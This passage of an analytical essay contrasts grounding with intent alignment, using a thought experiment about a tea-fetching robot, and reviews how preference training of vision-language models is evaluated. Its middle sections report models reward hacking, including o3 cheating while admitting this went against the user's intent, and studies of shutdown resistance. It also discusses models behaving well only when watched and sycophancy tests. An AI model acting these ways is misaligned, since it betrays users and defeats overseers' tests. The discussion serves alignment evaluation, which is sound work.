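| Factual grounding | Fails: the image doesn't support its report | Succeeds |
| Communicative grounding | Fails: they have different mugs in mind | Succeeds: she confirms what she meant |
| Intent alignment | Yes | No |

Symbol grounding doesn't favour either robot, because training towards a bad aim can also give a model internal states about the world.

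The user loses her tea both times, but the two robots need different repairs. A better camera would fix the first robot but make the second worse, because it would find more mugs to empty. Both robots fail under the behavioural definition of Leike and colleagues, which doesn't distinguish between these faults. It may still be the more useful definition for a user who only wants to know whether her tea is safe.

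Some real AI models have behaved like the second robot. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes how several models cheated on programming and research tasks to get higher scores. After OpenAI's o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. Models cheated in only 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but on one task from another set they eventually cheated in every run.

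METR contrasts this with an older program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect points without finishing the race. It had no concept of races or of what people wanted from it, so it couldn't have recognized that it was cheating. It lacked both understanding and the right aim, which isn't true of either of the two robots.

The evidence about o3 is strong but not conclusive. A model that condemns a plan when asked about it may not have considered the user's wishes while making the plan. METR also points out that a model might treat a test as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge. On some tasks, o3 reliably said its actions did fit the user's intentions. But the reasoning that OpenAI shared with METR also contained cheating strategies, and the instructions not to cheat should have made it clear that loopholes were not welcome.

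The explanation "because it gets a higher score" can also mislead. METR's tests didn't give the models any reward, so the cheating was probably a habit that earned rewards during training and carried over. Similarly, the second robot may pour away tea because doing so once earned points, even if it isn't trying to earn any now.

### Understanding a wish without acting on it

A system can fail to use what it knows about a person's wishes even with no sign of a competing goal. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. Some senders wanted recognition and others criticism. The messages ended with the same words in both cases, and only an earlier clause showed which the sender wanted.

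Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two wishes apart just before the model replied. With Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right every time at its best layer, even on wording it had not been trained on. A classifier given only which words each message contained was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. Yet when senders wanted recognition, the model gave it in only 65% of its normal replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest.

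Kwon then added a pattern related to the wish to the model's internal activity, and the share of suitable replies rose to 98%. The model evidently had information that it often didn't use. The probe worked equally well across six models, but only three had a clear behavioural problem. The other three already respected the wish for recognition in 82% to 93% of cases.

These results suggest that a model can identify what a user wants without acting on it, but they don't show that the models were trying to do something else. Offering feedback may just be a habit that instruction tuning strengthened. The added pattern was also an imprecise fix, since it could override an explicit request for criticism. Kwon's models have no obvious competing aim, like the first robot, but they do identify what the person wants, like the second.

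### An aim has to be about something

So far, grounding and intent alignment look independent. The best argument that they are connected starts from the fact that people want things to be true, not just to seem true. The user wants tea in her mug. If the robot swapped her mug for an empty one whose brown glaze made it look full from where she was sitting, she would be satisfied only until she picked it up and found no tea in it.

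John Wentworth develops this point in *The Pointers Problem*, using a simplified person who has a model of the world and chooses whatever she expects to be best. Let Z stand for the things she cares about, such as whether there is tea in her mug, and let u(Z) be how much she values them. She can't observe Z directly. She has only her observations, S, so when she judges how well things are going, she relies on an estimate:

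E[u(Z) | S]

A robot could raise this estimate by changing S, for example by swapping the mugs, but to give her what she wants, it has to improve u(Z) itself. "Mug", "tea" and "finished" are variables in her model of the world, so the robot needs to know what they correspond to outside her head or in its own model, which may divide the world differently. Wentworth calls finding this correspondence the pointers problem, because her concepts seem to her to point to real things.

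Wentworth gives a grim example of what happens without a solution. An AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low rankings to worlds whose pictures include mass graves, and higher rankings to worlds where the killing is just as bad but doesn't appear in the pictures. The AI concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they may be unable to predict the effects. Observing their choices isn't enough either, because someone can care about the happiness of people she will never meet, and her choices won't reveal this if they never affect those people.

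The user's concept may also correspond to nothing in the world. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world satisfies her. More ordinarily, a user might want the robot to look after her grandmother's mug, not knowing that somebody broke it years ago and replaced it with an identical one. A reply to Wentworth's post suggests that an AI should learn how people would want it to handle such cases, since people often revise their concepts when they discover a mistake. The robot could tell the user about the replacement and let her decide how much she cares about it.

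Wentworth argues that without such a correspondence, an AI cannot learn what people value, and "learning what people value" has no definite meaning. This seems right for goals that an AI has to infer and then pursue by itself, but it is less clear for other designs. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that this way of posing the problem assumes that the AI will learn or receive human values, an assumption that not every approach to alignment makes.

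The problem is also less serious for some concepts than for others. Wentworth expects that even an alien could recognise the pattern people call "tree", because seeing one tree helps predict what others will be like. The same is probably true of mugs. "Tidy" is harder, because whether a table is tidy depends more on the person looking at it.

The other part of the argument is that a system can't reliably carry out a request it hasn't understood. According to Gabriel, understanding the intention behind an instruction may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions people rely on to imply things. It may also take knowledge of the person's preferences. To infer that "the white mug" probably means the empty one, a robot has to know that people don't usually throw away tea they are still drinking.

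### What grounding is necessary for

To succeed at the errand, the robot needs a way to work out which mug the user meant and a way to find it, but it doesn't need every kind of grounding. It could find the mugs by touch, without locating anything in an image. It could do the errand without saying anything, and so have no statements to support. It could also guess correctly which mug she meant without establishing this with her, although it would sometimes fail if it always guessed.

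Alignment itself requires less. On Christiano's reading, the robot's aim has to refer to the user and what she wants, but the robot can be wrong about everything else, including the mug. That reference to the user is still necessary. Christiano says that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with a person, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned with that person. A thermostat, for example, can keep people comfortable without trying to do what they want.

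Intent alignment therefore seems to require some symbol grounding, because a system can't aim at a user's wishes if nothing inside it is about them. The pointers problem makes this requirement stricter, since the system's aim must refer to what the user actually wants. A robot whose aim refers to the user's smile or approval, when she wants something else, is aiming at the wrong thing. The robot with the poor camera, by contrast, aims at the right thing but has false beliefs about it.

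Visual and factual grounding aren't preconditions for alignment in the same way. A robot could be aligned even if it had no camera or often made unsupported statements by mistake. Communicative grounding isn't strictly necessary either, since a robot could try to help someone it has only observed. It also doesn't guarantee alignment, since the robot that pursues a score also asked which mug she meant.

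Grounding matters most when judging whether a robot is aligned, because bad behaviour is stronger evidence of misalignment when the robot's grounding is good. Suppose a tester initially thinks a robot is as likely to be aligned as not. An unaligned robot would always pour away the tea, while an aligned robot that couldn't tell the mugs apart would do so half the time. After watching the robot pour away the tea once, the tester should put the chance that it is unaligned at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. If an aligned robot would confuse the mugs only 2% of the time, that chance rises to 1 / (1 + 0.02), or about 98%.

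Unclear instructions can mislead a tester in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that models' apparent resistance to being shut down in one test disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing their task. Other prompts reduced the resistance without eliminating it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* tested thirteen models and also found that resistance varied with how strong and clear the instruction was. These results don't rule out a bad motive, but they show that a tester should check how a model interpreted its instructions before deciding why it disobeyed.

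Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If an unaligned robot leaves the tea alone whenever it thinks someone is watching, then passing a test in which it thinks it is being watched is no evidence that it is aligned. Better grounding doesn't fix this, and could make it worse by helping the robot notice the tester.

### Whether a trained model tries to do anything

The definition of intent alignment depends on "trying", and it isn't obvious how to apply that word to a trained model. One suggestion is that a model tries to achieve whatever its training rewarded. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares this with saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution selected animals for fitness, but they seek food, safety and mates. This comparison is a reason not to infer a robot's aim directly from its score.

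A second suggestion, inferring the aim from behaviour, is difficult because many different aims can explain the same actions, and an agent may fail at something it is trying to do. The same work points out a further difficulty for conversational models. The clearest evidence that a person is lying is often an action that contradicts what they said. A robot also has to act, by taking one mug or the other, but almost everything a chatbot does is also something it says. If it makes two contradictory statements, neither obviously reveals what it believes.

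Researchers can also look inside a model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its moves became less accurate as grids got larger or had more walls. Judged only by these moves, the model might seem to pursue the goal less consistently on difficult grids.

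Arghal and colleagues then used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of its own position and the goal's. The map was only roughly right, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Similar evidence could show that the robot with the poor camera was trying to follow the request. If its internal map showed a single white mug, taking that mug was a reasonable attempt.

One of their other tests is harder to interpret. They put a useless key on some grids that had no door. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The model may have had a weak second goal of collecting keys, or it may have learned from other games that keys are usually worth having, and the moves alone don't show which. In the second case, it was still trying to reach the goal square but was mistaken about how to get there.

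It can also be unclear in principle whether a system is mistaken about what someone wants or has a different aim. Suppose developers build a robot to infer people's wishes from their behaviour, and it infers that its user wants every cup in the house emptied. The robot acts on what it believes she wants, so on Christiano's definition it could count as aligned. But if it keeps this belief whatever she says, there is little reason to describe it as trying to do what she wants rather than trying to empty cups.

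A practical test is therefore to give the robot better information about what the user wants and see whether its behaviour changes. If she shows the first robot the mug by the wall and says, "I meant that one," it should leave her tea alone next time. The second robot already knew which mug she meant, so telling it again should make no difference. The test can't detect a robot that changes its behaviour only while she is watching, and it gives no clear answer for one that changes only sometimes. But we can use it without settling whether the robot has desires like a person's, and it measures something we couldn't learn from checking whether the robot locates and describes the mugs correctly.

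## Claims that preference training aligns vision-language models

Researchers who say that preference training has aligned a vision-language model usually point to how well its answers fit images or how often judges prefer them. Neither measure involves telling the model more about what a user wants and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Getting from such results to alignment with a user takes an argument, which runs roughly like this:

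1. Preference training makes a model's outputs better grounded.
2. Better grounded models are better aligned.
3. Preference training therefore aligns a model with what its user wants.

Papers rarely spell out the argument that preference training makes a vision-language model more grounded and therefore more aligned. It is persuasive partly because "grounded" and "aligned" can both change meaning along the way. The evidence that training improves grounding comes mostly from hallucination tests, which concern factual grounding. The step from "grounded" to "aligned" is most believable if "grounded" means communicative grounding, because a model that has established what the user meant is at least in a better position to do it. Similarly, better modality alignment might well reduce hallucination, but the argument's conclusion is about intent alignment.

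The argument is much weaker if "grounded" and "aligned" each keep one meaning throughout. If "grounded" always refers to factual grounding and "aligned" to intent alignment, the second step means that a model whose statements fit its images better is trying harder to do what its user wants. The robot that described both mugs correctly and poured away the tea for a higher score is a counterexample. If "grounded" always refers to communicative grounding, the first step requires evidence that training helps models establish what users meant, which hallucination tests can't provide. If "aligned" always refers to modality alignment, the argument may be sound, but its conclusion isn't about the user's intent.

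Descriptions of a single model, LLaVA-RLHF, show this shift in wording. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) set out to correct "misalignment between two modalities", but in their results they say that the model improved at "aligning with human values". *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) cited the same experiments as work that applied human feedback to improve alignment "with human intent".

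### What a rater's choice teaches

In the usual form of preference training, a rater sees an image m, a request q and two answers, a and b, and picks the better one. The standard mathematical model of this choice, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each answer a reward r. The probability that the rater prefers a is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(m, q, a) − r(m, q, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

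If the two answers have equal rewards, the probability of choosing a is 50%. It rises to 73% if a's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so the choices show which answer is better but not whether either is good.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by reducing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). They then train the vision-language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss but calculates the reward from the vision-language model's own probabilities:

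r(m, q, a) = β log [π(a | m, q) / π_ref(a | m, q)] + a term that is the same for every answer

Here π is the probability the model gives to the answer during training, π_ref is the probability it gave before training, and β controls how far π can move from π_ref.

Both methods fit the reward to the raters' choices, whatever criterion the raters used, so that criterion determines what the model learns. Neither method has a term for truth or for the user's intention. Suppose a user says, "Take the white mug to the sink," and raters compare two answers, "There are two white mugs, and the one on the left is empty" and "Which one do you mean?" A rater looking for hallucinations would call this a tie. A rater looking for information about the picture would choose the description, and one thinking about what the user needs might choose the question.

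The formula also doesn't capture why raters disagree. If 70% of them prefer the description, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. That difference is the same whether all the raters slightly preferred the description or 70% cared only about information and 30% only about the user's request.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) divide the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one into behaviour that people truly prefer, superficial features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. A model that learns the superficial features, such as particular words, can get more reward without improving. They count both trustworthiness and helpfulness as behaviour that people truly prefer, so even if training removed the effects of superficial features and random variation, people's choices alone wouldn't show how much of each quality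 the model had learned.

### Better ratings without better grounding

To train LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human comparisons of answers about images for about $3,000. They told the raters to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if the answers were equal on that. The raters were therefore judging mainly factual grounding, although the instructions also counted errors about the world as hallucinations.

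The reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. Sun and colleagues gave it extra information, such as human-written captions for the image, in a version they call Factually Augmented RLHF. They also penalised long answers, as well as wrong answers to questions that had a known correct answer.

They relied mainly on two benchmarks. For LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rated the model's answers relative to answers from a text-only GPT-4. They built the other, MMHal-Bench, from 96 questions that made an earlier LLaVA model hallucinate. GPT-4 scores these answers from 0 to 6. The version of the model with 7 billion parameters had these results, with F1 on the yes-or-no questions of POPE for comparison:

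| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| With ordinary RLHF added | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| With factually augmented RLHF added | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RLHF accounted for most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench but didn't improve the MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to earn rewards with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The raters had prioritized avoiding hallucination, so even judging answers on factual grounding didn't guarantee that the model would learn it. The MMHal-Bench score improved only with the extra facts and penalties, and only slightly.

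GPT-4 scored answers on MMHal-Bench without seeing the images, using a list of the objects in each image and an answer written by a person. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments of whether two models had hallucinated matched people's 94% of the time. Yu and colleagues considered GPT-4's scoring unreliable because the object lists were incomplete, so they had people check the answers instead. By their count, 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 70.8% for the original LLaVA. This supports the claim that factual grounding improved, but not that it improved by much.

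One of Sun and colleagues' examples of a more helpful answer shows how helpfulness and grounding can conflict. The question is where a photograph was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas." LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and attributed the name to the sign. Houston has another large airport, so the name looks like a guess, even if a good one. A rater might well prefer the more specific answer.

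The claim about human values is therefore based on tests of factual grounding and GPT-4's evaluations of the answers. Users who value accuracy have good reason to welcome the improvement, but the tests don't cover a wider set of values or measure whether the model acts on them.

### Learning from corrected facts

Yu and colleagues describe the behaviour of multimodal models as "not well aligned with human preferences" and give hallucination as the most obvious reason. For RLHF-V, they had annotators correct about 1,400 answers instead of choosing the better of two. They used each corrected version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. Annotators corrected an average of 2.65 segments per answer. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, and the rest attributes, actions and other details.

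The training used a form of DPO that gives the corrected segments more weight than the unchanged text. This removes much of the problem with length and style, because the two answers differ mainly in the facts. But it also means the model learns very little about what users want beyond accuracy, because an answer that misunderstood the request but described the picture correctly needed no correction.

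These are the results for RLHF-V and Muffin, the model that produced the original answers. The first three rows show how many answers contained a hallucination, so lower is better. The others are GPT-4's ratings of three kinds of response on LLaVA-Bench:

| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Object hallucination, human check | 33.6% | 21.9% |
| Any hallucination, human check | 74.7% | 55.5% |
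| Object hallucination, automatic check | 50.5% | 12.2% |
| Conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 |
| Detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 |
| Complex reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 |

According to the abstract, RLHF-V reduced the hallucination rate by 34.8%, which matches the drop in object hallucinations from 33.6% to 21.9%. The reduction across all types of hallucination was about 26%, and more than half of the answers still contained at least one.

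Some of this improvement may have come from changes other than preference training. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on human-answered questions about images and stopped cropping images during training, since a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. They report that both changes reduced hallucination.

Grounding here clearly means factual grounding, and the evidence for it is good. The evidence for alignment with preferences more generally is mixed, because GPT-4's ratings rose for conversation but fell for the other two kinds of response. Someone with a difficult question about a picture may have been better off with Muffin, despite its hallucinations.

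### Training with the images removed

Preference training doesn't necessarily teach a model to use the image, even though raters see it when they choose between answers. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing the image from every example in a set of 10,000 preferences. They used DPO to train one copy of Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on this set and another on the same preferences with the images included. The two did about equally well on MMHal-Bench, and the copy trained without images may have been slightly better.

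Wang and colleagues use the term "unconditional preference" for when a model learns what preferred answers tend to look like rather than which answer fits a particular picture. For example, it could learn that raters like a certain tone or level of detail. Training could then make answers more appealing without connecting them more closely to the image.

MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so a difference of one percentage point in the hallucination rate is about one answer. Two models can also get similar scores for different reasons. Still, the result shows that an improvement after multimodal preference training is not in itself evidence that the model learned anything from the images.

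As a remedy, Wang and colleagues added pairs in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. One image is the original, m, and the other, m′, is a cropped version that has lost much of the relevant information. The additional loss is

−log σ(r(m, q, a) − r(m′, q, a))

One loss term compares examples with the same request and answer but different images, so the model can reduce it only by using the image. Another term is meant to stop training from making the chosen answer less probable. This can happen in ordinary DPO because the loss still falls if the rejected answer's probability drops further than the chosen one's.

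| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, before | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

Ordinary DPO gave inconsistent results. For LLaVA, it increased hallucination on MMHal-Bench by 8 percentage points but reduced the share of captions with invented objects. The first step of the argument, that preference training improves grounding, therefore does not always hold, even when "grounding" just means factual grounding.

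mDPO did better on all of these measures. When experts compared answers from the two versions of Bunny, they judged the mDPO answer to be as good or better 89% of the time. On another benchmark, though, Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the annotated objects after mDPO, down from 75.6% before any preference training, so some of its improvement may come from saying less. This doesn't explain the result for LLaVA, which mentioned slightly more objects than before.

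Wang and colleagues describe preference optimisation as a way to align models with human preferences so that they respond better to human needs, but they mostly measured factual grounding. Their method makes the model's answers depend more on the picture, but the model still could not distinguish between two users who gave it the same picture and the same request.

### Broader preferences

Later datasets cover more than hallucination, which makes claims about alignment more plausible but also harder to interpret. *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (2025) compares five preference datasets and methods. RLHF-V and two others mainly target hallucination or trustworthiness. VLFeedback uses GPT-4V to rate answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. MMPR, the largest, has three million pairs and is mainly meant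 to improve reasoning. Many of its preferred answers were chosen because they match a known solution. A developer could call a model trained on any of these "preference-aligned".

The word "alignment" can also refer to style. *M2-omni* (2025) describes "alignment tuning" as a stage that improves the quality and consistency of a chatbot's responses. It is meant to fix problems such as answers that are too short, badly formatted, irrelevant or hallucinated.

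*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the most carefully built of the broader datasets. More than 50 annotators spent two months producing over 120,000 comparisons of answers to about 30,000 requests about images and videos. They scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers and explained their rankings.

Zhang and colleagues say that the helpfulness score ensures assistance "aligned with the user's intent". They asked annotators to judge whether the answer gives useful context, follows the user's instructions and improves the user's understanding of the image or task, but their guidelines don't mention intent. The annotators had no user to consult, so when a request was unclear, they had to rely on their own idea of what someone would want.

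Zhang and colleagues trained several models with a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in reward. These are some of the results for LLaVA-OV-7B:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in WildVision, a conversation benchmark | 15.2 | 37.2 |
| Average rate of unsafe behaviour | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| MMHal-Bench score | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 38.54% | 38.54% |
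| Captions with an invented object | 44.00% | 41.67% |
| Accuracy on RealWorldQA, questions about everyday scenes | 66.41% | 65.75% |

Conversation and safety improved greatly, but factual grounding barely changed. The MMHal-Bench score rose even though the model hallucinated in 37 of the 96 answers both before and after preference training. The score also reflects the overall quality of an answer, so GPT-4o, the judge in this study, may have rated the answers without hallucinations as more informative after training.

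The argument from grounding to alignment therefore doesn't explain this success. If the model came closer to what people want, it did so mostly without better grounding. The large fall in unsafe behaviour is also a reason to take the broader dataset seriously, because it shows that preference training can change much more than how a model describes pictures. The fall doesn't show that the model adapts to a particular user, and a justified refusal of a harmful request may even go against what the user wants.

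*OmniAlign-V* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) treats alignment with human preference as following instructions and giving helpful assistance, which is closer to ordinary ideas of helpfulness. It introduces a training set of about 205,000 examples and a 252-item benchmark, MM-AlignBench, in which GPT-4o judges which of two answers is better.

Their claim doesn't depend mainly on any of the four meanings of grounding. An answer can win because it fits the picture, covers more of the request or is better organised. GPT-4o also has no more access to an actual user's intentions than Zhang and colleagues' annotators did. A high win rate is reasonable evidence that a model responds better to the words of a request. It would be stronger evidence of alignment with users if the people who wrote the requests had also judged the answers.

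Some of the improvement from preference training may come from copying a better model. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) found that learning from highly ranked answers had a benefit similar to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues took many of their answers from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model that imitates these answers will probably become more useful, but it could learn what good answers look like without learning to infer what each user wants.

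Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B with preferences based on how well its answers followed instructions, then tested it on hallucination, visual question answering and text understanding. They present the results as better general comprehension, which fairly describes what these tests measure. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) organises the field around where alignment can be applied, how to build datasets, how to evaluate algorithms and which algorithms should come next. Its main questions do not include what the models should be aligned with.

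### What developers' alignment assessments cover

Some developers use "alignment" for something much closer to intent alignment when they assess a finished model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and safety, includes an alignment assessment that covers reward hacking (whether the model pursues scores in unintended ways), sabotage capability (whether it could undermine people's work) and evaluation awareness (whether it can tell that someone is testing it). For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also lists sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

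A model can do well on the preference benchmarks and badly on these assessments, or the other way round. Readers can't tell from the subjects' names whether the tests used images, because researchers can test each subject with text alone. A good result on text might not carry over to requests about photographs or screenshots.

An image-based test of sycophancy could separate two failures that a hallucination benchmark would count as the same mistake. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the two mugs and says, "Both of these are empty, right?" A model that answers "yes" might have failed to detect the tea, or it might have detected the tea and agreed anyway. A tester could first ask a neutral question about what is in each mug. If the model mentions the tea then but agrees with the user later, its vision is probably not the problem.

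### When accuracy is what the user wants

Accuracy is often a fair proxy for what the user wants, because someone who asks what is in a picture usually wants a correct answer. Yu and colleagues mention guiding people with visual impairments as one use for these models. A blind user who asks whether a mug is empty before picking it up could burn herself if the model invents an answer.

The proxy also works for many requests that aren't questions. A model can't write a useful caption, find a fault in a machine or compare two products from photographs if it gets the contents of the images wrong. Leike and colleagues define alignment behaviourally, as acting in accordance with the user's intentions. By that definition, reducing hallucinations would often improve alignment itself.

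The proxy works best when models make many mistakes. Suppose that 80 of every 100 requests ask for a plain description, and the other 20 are about one of two similar objects without making clear which. A model that describes objects correctly 60% of the time and picks the right object in half of the unclear cases satisfies 48 + 6 = 54 of the requests. If its accuracy rises to 90%, it satisfies 72 + 9 = 81. At 60% accuracy, most complaints would be about incorrect descriptions, so reducing hallucination would be the obvious priority.

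But even perfect accuracy would satisfy only 80 + 10 = 90 of them, because the other ten would get a true statement about the wrong object. As models become more accurate, such cases make up a larger share of the remaining failures. A hallucination score then becomes a weaker measure of whether users got what they wanted, and even a perfect score would not reveal the model's goal.

### Where the proxy fails

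Ambiguous requests are the clearest problem. Suppose a user uploads the photograph of the two white mugs and asks, "What's in the white mug?" "Tea" is accurate for one mug and "nothing" for the other. If 80% of raters assume she means the mug with tea, they will prefer "tea", and the best-fitting difference in reward between the two answers is ln(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39.

DPO can turn this majority into near certainty. Under its reward formula, a model that fits these preferences perfectly multiplies the odds of answering "tea" instead of "nothing" by e^(1.39 / β). With β = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used for mDPO, this is 4^10, or about a million. Training normally stops well short of that point, but it still pushes the model towards the majority's guess and away from the fifth of users who might have meant the other mug.

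Asking which mug she means would be better, but the training data often does little to encourage this. Zhang and colleagues split longer conversations into single turns, and Sun and colleagues used only the first question of each conversation for reinforcement learning. A rater could still reward a good clarifying question if a model produced one, but would have to imagine the rest of the conversation.

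A different problem arises when a request is based on a false assumption. Sun and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a parked motorcycle with no rider, paired with the question, "What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in the image?" The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with more instruction tuning answered that the rider was a man.

LLaVA-RLHF answered that there wasn't enough information to determine the rider's gender. It noted that the motorcycle was parked but went on to discuss what gender the rider could be and warned against making assumptions. The answer does contain less hallucination, as Sun and colleagues claim, but it never tells the user that there is no rider, the fact that would correct her mistake. They also acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench.

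Here the user's interest and factual grounding mostly coincide, so better training can help. Wang and colleagues report that Bunny often accepted false descriptions in questions after ordinary DPO, and they show an example in which the model corrected one after mDPO. The choice of rater also matters. Zhang and colleagues describe a geometry problem that asks for the length of a side without giving enough information to find it. GPT-4o, as a rater, ranked a wrong answer highest, while the human annotators recognised that the problem had no solution. Training on such a model's preferences would teach other models to answer questions they should challenge.

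Requests are hardest when their purpose differs from their wording. Suppose a user asks, "How many mugs are on the table?" because two guests are coming and she wants to know whether there are enough for them. "Two" correctly answers her question, but one of the mugs still has her tea in it, so only one is free. A rater who sees only the photograph and the question can't know about the guests, and would probably prefer "two" to a longer answer that mentions the tea. The rater would be right if the user were counting her crockery.

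To distinguish these two users, the model would need information from earlier in the conversation or from the user herself. More accurate descriptions would not supply it, and neither would more raters who all see the same thing. To test whether preference training helps with this, researchers could keep the photograph and question the same, change what the user said beforehand, and compare the model's answers before and after training. If training helped, the model would mention the tea more often to the woman expecting guests and still answer just "two" to the one counting crockery.

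## Grounding in agents that act on screens and in rooms

A model that answers a question about a photograph leaves the user to decide what to do with the answer, but an agent acts by itself and can delete a file or empty a mug before the user notices a mistake. Researchers who build agents also use "grounding" in two technical senses that concern action. For an agent that operates a computer, it usually means finding the right place to click to follow an instruction. For a robot, it often means limiting plans to what the robot can do in its current surroundings.

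### Finding the place to click

A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, a key press or a line of code, then receives another screenshot and repeats the process. Grounding is the step that turns an instruction such as "open the export menu" into a pair of screen coordinates. It resembles locating a mug in a photograph, except that the output is a point and the targets are much smaller.

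Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) built *ScreenSpot-Pro*, a test of this step that developers still use. They asked people with at least five years' experience of a program to capture their screens during normal work, draw a box around one element and write an instruction for it. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications including Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. Some instructions describe what an element does instead of how it looks. For "delete file or folder", the model has to identify which icon deletes things.

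A click is correct if it falls inside the target's box. If a model returns a box, the centre of the model's box counts as the click. This test is more forgiving than IoU, the overlap score used for photographs. For a target 100 pixels wide, a box of the right size that is 40 pixels too far to the right has an IoU of only 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5, but its centre is still inside the target, so the click would work.

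The task is difficult because the targets are small. They fill 0.07% of the screenshot on average, which is a square about 51 pixels wide on a 2,560 by 1,440 screen. Li and colleagues also turned off monitor scaling, which many people use to enlarge text and buttons, so everyday screens may be easier.

The best model at launch, OS-Atlas-7B, got 18.9% of the clicks right. Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o guess which part of the window contained the target, crop the screenshot to that part and repeat. With this help and no further training, OS-Atlas-7B reached 48.1%. The model could evidently find many targets once it had less to search, although GPT-4o also supplied information about where buttons usually appear in programs.

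Scores have since risen substantially. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 92.7% without tools, compared with 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Like the standard tests on photographs, ScreenSpot-Pro has one right answer per instruction. At least two annotators reviewed each item and removed any ambiguity. A high score therefore shows that a model can find the delete button, but not that it can identify which of two similar files the user wants to delete.

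### Limiting a plan to what a robot can do

If someone asks a robot's language model for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the room doesn't have one or the robot can't use it. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with SayCan, a Google system that uses a language model to choose a robot's next step.

Their robot had 551 skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". Before each step, SayCan calculates two numbers for every available skill:

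- p(ℓ | i), the language model's estimate that a skill with description ℓ is a suitable next step for instruction i, given the steps already taken
- p(c | s, ℓ), the estimated chance that the robot would complete the skill if it started now, in state s

The score is their product:

score = p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score. SayCan then adds that skill's description to the list of steps and scores all the skills again. This repeats until the option "done" has the highest score.

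The second number comes from a value function, which predicts how much reward an action will bring. During training, a skill earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward therefore equals the probability of success, so the value function can serve as an estimate of what is possible.

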